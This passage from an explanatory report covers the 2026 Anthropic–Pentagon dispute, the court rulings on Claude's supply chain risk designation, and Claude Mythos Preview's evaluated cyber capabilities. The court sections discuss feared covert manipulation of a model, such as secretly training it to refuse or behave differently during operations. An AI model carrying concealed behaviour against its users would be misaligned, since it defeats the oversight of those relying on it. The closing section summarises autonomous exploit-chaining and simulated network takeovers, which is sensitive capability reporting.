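Amodei set out the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but he objected that current frontier models are not reliable enough to run them and that a mistake could kill American troops or civilians. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

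He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little by itself, and combing through millions of them used to require an impractical number of people. AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. Michael said that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred both uses and that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

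This answer is reasonable for weapons, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing of autonomous systems and the military knows more than a lab does about how weapons perform in combat. But a lab knows more about how its own model fails, so the Pentagon had reason to take Anthropic's warning seriously even if it wanted the final say.

The Pentagon's answer is weaker on surveillance. Amodei was worried about data purchases that are currently legal, so saying that mass surveillance is illegal did not address his concern. The Pentagon could still argue that Congress, not a supplier, should close this gap in the law. But if the Pentagon really had no interest in either use, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted it little in practice, and its objection must have been mainly to a supplier setting the limit at all. That is a sensible reason to choose another supplier,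 but it does not by itself explain why the Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a security risk.

### Venezuela and the February deadline

In January 2026, American forces raided Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. News reports the following month said the military had used Claude in the operation, although Reuters could not determine whether Maven was involved. The reports drew wider attention to the contract dispute because Claude now appeared to have a role in combat missions.

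Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive, speaking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The operation may have been the Venezuelan raid, but the District Court refers to it only as the "Operation Incident". The Pentagon's records do not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude. The episode may have made officials doubt that Anthropic would support future missions, but it is not evidence that the company interfered with the operation.

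Both sides also argued in public. Amodei had published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. News coverage quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and he did not describe its models as unsafe or insecure. But he gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential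 to it. On 26 February he wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand.

### The orders of 27 February

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the six-month phase-out, but cited no statute.

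A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". An unnamed source in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) said Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal at that moment. According to the source, the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of Americans' data, including location, browsing and financial records bought from brokers. If this is accurate, the use that Amodei had warned about was still under negotiation when the talks collapsed.

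Hegseth also declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude for its accounting. It would also have forced Google, which had its own Pentagon contract, to choose between the military and its business with Anthropic. According to The Nightly's *Pentagon declares Anthropic a threat to national security*, Anthropic replied that evening that federal law did not permit such a broad ban.

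The formal documents were narrower. The section 3252 determination, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, excluded Anthropic only from work on the Pentagon's national security systems. Anthropic received his letter the next day. The Pentagon made the section 4713 designation alongside the determination, and announced on 5 March that it had informed Anthropic, as Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. That day, the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future defence contracts.

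The talks continued after Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." This is hard to reconcile with Michael's memo of 2 March, which called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. It would make more sense if he saw the designation partly as a way to win better terms.

### Agencies and contractors cut ties

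Civilian agencies acted on Trump's post within hours, although they had no part in the contract dispute. The General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department officials told colleagues to cancel "everything with Anthropic ASAP". Over the following days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and parts of the Commerce Department withdrew Claude, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders.

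Ten defence start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures stopped using Claude for defence work and began replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic, a party to the lawsuit, told the court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained fully in place.

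On 26 March, Lin suspended the 27 February orders and the section 3252 designation, which allowed Anthropic to keep working with civilian agencies. The section 4713 designation stayed in force, so the company remained excluded from Pentagon contracts.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

On the morning of 27 February, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines on military use. By the end of the day, OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. The next day it published key clauses in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems that score citizens.

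OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", a term Anthropic had refused. The contract's limits mostly follow existing rules. For example, the model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The exception Anthropic wanted for autonomous weapons would have applied even where no such rule existed.

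The Pentagon writes its own policies, so it could loosen this limit by changing a policy. OpenAI says this would not work because the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today. The published clauses give a date for the weapons directive, 25 January 2023, but include no general provision that ties the contract to the current versions of the other rules.

OpenAI relied more on technical controls. The Pentagon can reach the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safeguards and can update the filters that detect prohibited uses. Security-cleared OpenAI staff are also involved. OpenAI argued that this protects its red lines better than a usage policy. The argument has some merit, since Anthropic could not observe how the military used Claude. OpenAI also argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which the agreement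 does not allow. This restriction would rule out a drone that has to work without a connection, but a drone with a data link could in principle take instructions from a model in the cloud.

If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon gave OpenAI more practical power to interrupt military use than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. Concern about operational reliability is therefore less likely to fully explain the break with Anthropic. The Pentagon may have cared more that OpenAI accepted the principle that the military could use its models for all lawful purposes, or it may have trusted OpenAI more after months of conflict with Anthropic.

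The surveillance clause changed within days. The first version prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information" but did not mention data bought from brokers, which was central to Amodei's objection. On 2 March OpenAI announced an additional ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including through "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a new agreement. The ban applies only to intentional surveillance, so it might not cover information about Americans that the military gathers while pursuing a foreign target. Still, the Pentagon accepted a limit on purchased data three days after its talks with Anthropic broke down.

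Amodei, one of the harshest critics, called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "straight up lies" in an internal memo that The Information published in early March. He wrote it just after OpenAI, a rival, had replaced his company, and before OpenAI announced the additional clause. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, criticised the Pentagon's side of the deal and described "all lawful use" as highly unusual contract language. OpenAI opposed the designation of Anthropic and said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms.

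### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon kept using Claude for about seven months after Trump's order, including during the war with Iran. A BBC report carried by the Guatemalan newspaper Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, cited several people familiar with the matter who said the military had used Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran until late September. The Pentagon had missed its own target of ending that use by the end of August.

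It did not explain the delay. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that Claude was so deeply integrated into Maven that it would have been hard to remove quickly. Reuters had reported in March that Palantir would have to substitute another model and rebuild parts of the software. Meanwhile, OpenAI's tools had spread in some military departments.

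The military's long wartime use of Claude counts against the claim that it was too dangerous to keep, because the military relied on it when failure would have done the most harm. But it also shows how dependent the Pentagon had become on one supplier, which was part of its argument against letting that supplier set conditions.

On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. A spokesperson confirmed this to MeriTalk for its article *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The announcement came ten days after the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the section 4713 designation.

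Two weeks later, 17 former senior security officials asked that court to reconsider. They warned that labs could not keep their safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Michael defended the exclusion on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic's terms barred weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain "besides weapons developers". Those bans would be much broader than the two exceptions Amodei had described in February. Asked whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for "war activities", supply chain work or anything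 Anthropic refused to allow. His answer was narrower than the October statement and left open whether the Pentagon was using Anthropic's models for other work, such as finding software flaws.

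## The court rulings on Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic through designations under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. It won in California in August 2026 but lost in Washington in September, and the surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon contracts.

### The two statutes

Section 3252, the older law, lets the Secretary of Defense exclude a risky supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, commanding troops and operating weapons. Congress wrote it out of concern in 2010 that an enemy could plant counterfeit parts or malicious code in the computer systems the Pentagon bought from a global industry. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the U.S.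 District Court for the Northern District of California.

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It gives the head of any executive agency a similar power over that agency's purchases, and it covers information technology in general.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain risk | An adversary may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | Any person may sabotage the technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or otherwise manipulate it |
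| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings |
| Procedure | Consultation with procurement officials, a written determination and an explanation to Congress | A joint recommendation by senior officials, notice to the supplier with 30 days to respond, a written determination and notice to Congress. In urgent cases the agency can act first and give notice later |
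| What it bars | The supplier's products in national security systems, including through subcontractors | The supplier's products in the agency's covered technology purchases, including through subcontractors |
| Court review | A federal district court, with a possible bar where the government limits disclosure | The D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days of notice |

The 2018 law, section 4713, refers to "any person" manipulating a product, while the older law refers to an "adversary" subverting a system. Both differences make section 4713 easier to apply to an American company that openly disagrees with the government.

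Agencies normally exclude a contractor through suspension or debarment, which give the company notice and a chance to respond. The Pentagon could also have let its business with Anthropic dwindle through ordinary purchasing decisions. Instead, it used the 2018 act, which the administrative law blog Notice & Comment described as "rarely used."

Hegseth's letters of 3 March applied to all of Anthropic's affiliates, products and services, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explained that challenges under the 2018 act go to the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic's suit in a San Francisco district court challenged the section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

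A clause in Section 3252 seems to rule out a lawsuit like Anthropic's. If the government limits disclosure of its determination, no federal court may review action taken "under such authority". Lawfare argued that this phrase might cover only the decision to withhold information, and that Anthropic had other ways to sue even if it covered the designation itself. Judge Rita Lin heard the case despite the clause, and the Pentagon filed its entire record on the public docket.

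### Judge Lin's injunction and her reading of section 3252

On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order based on a judge's view of who is likely to win. It restored the situation that existed before Trump's and Hegseth's posts of 27 February. The Pentagon could still stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask the appeals court to suspend the injunction in the meantime.

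Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims on 27 August. Summary judgment is a final ruling without a trial, allowed when the parties do not dispute any fact that could change the result. She held that the section 3252 designation violated the statute and that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

Lin's main statutory argument was that Congress had aimed section 3252 at "covert acts or hacks", not at a supplier's open position on contract terms. The Pentagon's entire rationale was in Michael's four-page memo of 2 March. He argued that Anthropic's restrictions gave it an "operational veto" and that this met the legal definition of a supply chain risk. Lin saw no connection between such restrictions and sabotage. She wrote that the limits Congress had put on the Secretary's power would be meaningless if stubbornness in a negotiation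 could turn a supplier into an adversary.

The government's stronger argument was that even if Anthropic could not alter a model already installed on military systems, it could secretly train the next version of Claude to behave differently, and the Pentagon might not notice because AI models are opaque. Lin did not deny that this was possible in theory. But the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the argument applied equally to Anthropic's competitors. The Pentagon also tested each new version and decided when to install it, and it offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate.

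That left trust as the only difference between Anthropic and other suppliers. The government pointed to Anthropic's hostile public statements, its contract terms and the executive's question about a military operation. Lin held that none of this gave the Pentagon an articulable reason to expect sabotage, even if she deferred to its expertise as much as possible.

She also found that the government's explanation had shifted. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. The government later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". This shift is weak evidence of bad faith, since an agency may drop a technical claim because it was mistaken. The timing is stronger evidence, because Michael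 wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation, and the record contained no supply chain concern about Anthropic from before that order.

The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his letters to Congress discussed any. Pentagon regulations call for the Under Secretary for Intelligence to write the risk assessment, but Michael, who held a different post, wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. The government argued that these errors were harmless. Lin answered that nobody could know whether Hegseth would have decided differently with fuller information.

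The obvious less intrusive measure was to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to help with. The government replied that Claude could still reach it inside another company's product, with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a reasonable concern, given how deeply Claude was built into Palantir's Maven system. But Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already limit subcontracts with excluded companies.

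### Retaliation and due process in the California ruling

The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

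The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a contract dispute. Lin disagreed, because Amodei had been publicly discussing how far the government should use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. She found evidence of motive in the posts in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memo was probably more damaging, because it was the Pentagon's formal justification. He wrote that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department, and he listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

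The government said it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused its terms without speaking publicly. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after he refused to drop the two restrictions. Lin answered that the Pentagon had worked under similar restrictions for two years, and in that time had given Anthropic a top secret clearance and praised its work. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public.

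She also relied on a government filing that said Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She read this as conceding that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. That reading is open to question, because on 24 February Hegseth had given Anthropic the choice of accepting the terms or being punished, and Michael was still trying to reach a deal after the designation.

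The timeline does not clearly favour either explanation. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, which suggests the contract was the main issue. But the threat came after weeks of press coverage, and Amodei refused and criticised the terms in the same statement. The memo supports Lin's view more clearly, since Michael could have explained the risk from the restrictions without mentioning the press.

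When the government acts as an employer or customer, courts give it more freedom and balance its interests against the speaker's, a test named after the 1968 case *Pickering v. Board of Education*. Lin held that the test did not apply because barring a company from every agency and forbidding military contractors to deal with it goes far beyond ending a contract. She wrote that the government would have lost under *Pickering* too, since its measures were much broader than any security risk it had identified. At the hearing, she asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and the government's lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

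The due process claim concerned the lack of warning. Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must usually give a company notice and a chance to respond before it both damages the company's reputation and takes away a legal right. Lin found both harms, because officials had labelled Anthropic a danger to national security and removed its right to compete for federal work. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only through the lawsuit. With earlier notice, it could have explained that it had no access to installed models.

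For this part of her ruling, Lin relied heavily on a decision by the D.C. Circuit, which was considering Anthropic's other case. That court had ruled nine days earlier that the government should have given Hesai Technology notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a "Chinese military company". Officials may act before giving notice in an emergency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money out of reach. Lin found no such urgency in Anthropic's case.

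The government won on some claims. Lin rejected the argument that Trump had violated the separation of powers, because Anthropic had not shown that he lacked any constitutional authority for his order. She also ruled for several agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, on the claim that agencies had imposed sanctions without legal authority, because those agencies had not made final decisions. But she set aside the section 3252 designation, granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by seven days.

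The America First Policy Institute, whose senior fellow Joel Thayer had filed a brief for the government, accepted that national security "cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review". But it objected that Lin had given too little weight to the operational risk from a supplier's conditions. Her ruling still lets the Pentagon avoid this risk by buying from another supplier. If no other model is good enough, neither buying elsewhere nor excluding Anthropic would help.

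### The D.C. Circuit's refusal to suspend the section 4713 designation

On 11 March Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case went on. The company said it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in contracts. It also pointed out that the Pentagon was demanding up to six more months of access to Claude while forbidding its contractors to use it.

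On 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026), they acknowledged "novel and difficult questions" about what counts as a supply chain risk and what makes a case urgent enough for the shortened procedure. They left these unanswered and compared the harm to each side instead, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). A suspension would have meant judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI technology during an active war, according to the summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The panel considered this worse than a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". It did agree to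 decide the case quickly.

Most outside groups that filed briefs supported Anthropic, including 149 former judges, employees of OpenAI and Google, and the American Civil Liberties Union. The docket lists only one outside brief for the government at this stage, from Thayer. Four technology trade associations argued in TechNet's *Trade Associations Amicus Brief* (2026) that the Pentagon had not followed section 4713's procedure and had in effect debarred Anthropic without the usual protections. The associations had a commercial interest in the outcome because their members sell to the government and could face the same treatment.

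### The May hearing and the June reaffirmation

The judges heard the case on 19 May. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth's decision. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box". Whitford's (2026) *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'* reported that Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, described the Pentagon's actions as "spectacular overreach".

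The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main issue was trust. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), she spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had used the designation because it needed to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that if the government did not trust the company, it could simply stop doing business with it, which would be less intrusive.

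New restrictions are a more specific worry than secret sabotage. A customer can reasonably expect a lab that has added conditions once to ask for more, but any supplier can ask for new terms in a negotiation, and the customer can refuse them. A new restriction would threaten an operation only if Anthropic could impose it on a model already in use or had built it into a new version without telling the Pentagon.

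Two days after the hearing, the judges asked both sides for further written arguments. Anthropic was also waiting for the Pentagon to reconsider the designation. The Pentagon reaffirmed it on 3 June after a period for reconsideration, whereas Hegseth had made the original designation within days of his public post. Anthropic then had two petitions before the court, which the judges combined on 24 June, and the parties filed more briefs until early August.

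### Judge Katsas's argument

On 25 September the court rejected both of Anthropic's petitions by two votes to one (192 F.4th 537). Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution.

According to Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not perform certain national security functions that the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by its contract. His wording follows the definition of a supply chain risk in section 4713, which covers the risk that any person may manipulate the design of a product. On this reading, it was enough that Anthropic might build its own view of the permitted uses into a model the military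 relied on. The Pentagon did not have to show that the company was an enemy or wanted to harm the country.

The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon enough reason to think the model could be unreliable in military operations, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

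This does not directly contradict Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch off an installed model, because a model can also stop working by refusing a task. For example, a future Claude trained to avoid helping with autonomous attacks might wrongly refuse to identify an incoming missile. Testing would catch many such refusals but cannot cover every situation in a war. The argument's weakness is that any lab's model might refuse a legitimate request, so the majority needed the contract dispute to explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than its competitors.

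Katsas thought it was Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology, and the court's to check whether he had stayed within the law. The majority also accepted that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds, according to Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*. This answered one of the questions the panel had left open in April.

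The constitutional claims also failed. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to designate Anthropic after the company refused to allow the two uses, and rejected the claim that officials had punished it for its views. Lin, by contrast, linked the designation mainly to the company's public statements.

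At the May hearing, Katsas had suggested setting aside "all the crazy rhetoric" about Anthropic, because the Pentagon would still be worried that the model was unpredictable. Even if officials were furious with Anthropic, their motives might not matter, because the government defeats a retaliation claim if it would have made the same decision without the supplier's speech.

However, a reasonable security concern shows only that the Pentagon could have excluded Anthropic anyway. Lin held that the government had to prove it would have done so. Evidence that the Pentagon had also excluded a supplier that had similar restrictions but stayed silent would have been more persuasive, but the government had never before used such a designation in a dispute like this one.

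### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson disagreed with the majority's reading of the 2018 act. In her view, an agency may not use the act to exclude a supplier for "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", ABC News reported. On that reading, the act did not cover Anthropic's conduct.

Her reading fits the other words in the definition. Sabotage and malicious functions both involve intent to harm the customer, which suggests that "otherwise manipulate" covers something similar. If the phrase included every openly stated limit on a product, an agency could designate a software company for enforcing an ordinary licence. The majority could respond that Congress wrote "any person" and did not require all manipulation to be malicious. It could add that the Pentagon feared a change in Claude's design, which goes further than enforcing a contract.

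The government's theory was that Anthropic might one day act on its principles in secret. Anthropic's public statements show how strongly it held those principles, but they are poor evidence that it would deceive the military about them. A company that announces its limits lets the customer plan around them or go elsewhere, and it has less reason to secretly build them into a model.

### How far the two rulings conflict

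The two courts applied different statutes, so their rulings do not conflict over what either one means. Lin could be right that section 3252 requires something like a covert attack by an adversary, and Katsas could also be right that section 4713 covers manipulation by anyone. But Henderson read section 4713 much as Lin read section 3252, so the difference in wording did not settle the question even within the D.C. Circuit.

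The judges disagreed more sharply about the facts. Lin found no articulable reason to believe that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, but Katsas found it reasonable to fear that the company would manipulate the model's design. They differed partly because they required different amounts of explanation. Lin wanted evidence connecting Anthropic's conduct to a future act of sabotage and considered the Pentagon's testing an important safeguard, while the majority gave more weight to the Secretary's judgement about an unpredictable technology.

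The courts also reached opposite results on retaliation, although they were judging different actions. Lin's case included Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, both of which were hard to explain as protection for military software. The D.C. Circuit considered only the section 4713 designation. A judge could consistently find the broad measures retaliatory and the narrower one lawful. But the rulings are hard to reconcile on the designations, because Lin also held that the section 3252 designation was itself retaliation, and Hegseth signed it on the same day as the one the D.C. Circuit upheld.

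The due process question depends mainly on urgency. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without notice, while the majority accepted that there was one. Urgency may also explain why the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai in August and against Anthropic in September. Anthropic's best evidence against an emergency is the Pentagon's planned six-month phase-out. The government could answer that it needed time to replace Claude in existing systems but had to immediately stop new work from relying on it.

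Neither court held that the Pentagon must buy Claude, and Lin wrote that no one disputed the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government had conceded in California that no statute authorised the ban, but refused to agree to an order blocking it.

### What Anthropic may sell

Under the two rulings, Anthropic may sell Claude to civilian agencies such as the Treasury and the State Department. Lin's injunction stops the agencies in the case from carrying out Trump's blanket ban, but it does not require them to buy Claude. They can still choose another model on price or performance.

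Anthropic may not supply the Pentagon with products covered by the section 4713 designation, directly or as a subcontractor. A defence contractor therefore may not use Claude in its Pentagon work. It may still use Claude for other customers and its own business, as MeriTalk explained after the April order left Anthropic in the same position. An aircraft maker, for example, could use Claude to answer questions from airlines but not to write software for a fighter jet.

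The boundary can be hard to apply within one company. Engineers may reuse code from a commercial project in a military one, or an office may prepare documents for both. Trade associations told Lin that some of their members did not know what rules applied when a government product already included work produced with Claude. A cautious contractor may avoid the problem by dropping Claude altogether, so Anthropic can lose more business than the designation formally bars.

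### The petition for rehearing and the California appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, known as a rehearing en banc. This requires a majority vote of the court's active judges, who usually reserve it for conflicts between decisions or questions of exceptional importance. The 17 former security officials who warned that the ruling would undermine labs' safety commitments filed an outside brief supporting the request. The government opposed the request on 18 November.

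Morse argued two days later that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence, and courts refuse most petitions for rehearing. But the unfamiliar statute and the strong dissent make this petition more likely than most to be granted. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

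If the full court agrees to rehear the case, Anthropic would still be excluded, because the judges refused in April to suspend the designation. To lift the exclusion, the company would need a new suspension or a final victory. If the court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides had agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so the September decision removed the reason for the pause. The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction that Lin has since replaced with a permanent one, so the government has to challenge her final judgment separately to overturn it. The D.C. Circuit's opinion does not bind the Ninth Circuit, and if Anthropic wins there on the retaliation claim, the Supreme Court will have a stronger reason to settle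 the disagreement between the two courts.

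## Access to Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 executive order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Judge Lin had just suspended Trump's order against the company, but the Pentagon was still excluding it from defence work. Within weeks, the Trump administration, which had spent a year opposing AI rules, was checking lists of the model's users and drafting an order on government review of such models before release.

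### The abilities that alarmed officials

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers value such flaws because the software's makers do not know about them and so have not fixed them. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated tests had run another flawed line of code, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them. According to the company, the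 model found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in impressive results, so the independent tests in the British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* are better evidence. The institute used capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

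The institute also tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial systems. A month later, a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

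These networks were easier targets than many real ones because they had no defenders watching and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* notes that sceptics also pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and had not caused a catastrophe. That makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but a second model with similar skills is unlikely to reassure a government worried about hacking.

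Accounts of the reaction inside the White House come mostly from unnamed people. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* article carried by Hindustan Times, quotes a senior official calling the model a "red flashing light" that led to days of round-the-clock calls. *How Anthropic's mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, another *Journal* article, carried by Mint, reports that Vice President JD Vance was alarmed on a call with the heads of the largest AI companies.

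Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the administration's response to Mythos largely because he feared that AI-led attacks could severely disrupt the banking system, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Banks depend on much of the same software, so one unknown flaw could expose many of them at once.

Officials also wanted to use the model. On 29 April, Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported, again from unnamed sources, that the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain risk designation and adopt Mythos. Government lawyers were defending that designation in court at the time. The two positions were compatible in principle, because a model unsuitable for military operations might still be useful for finding flaws in a civilian agency's software. But the plan made it harder to present Anthropic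 as a company the government could not trust at all.

### How Project Glasswing allotted access

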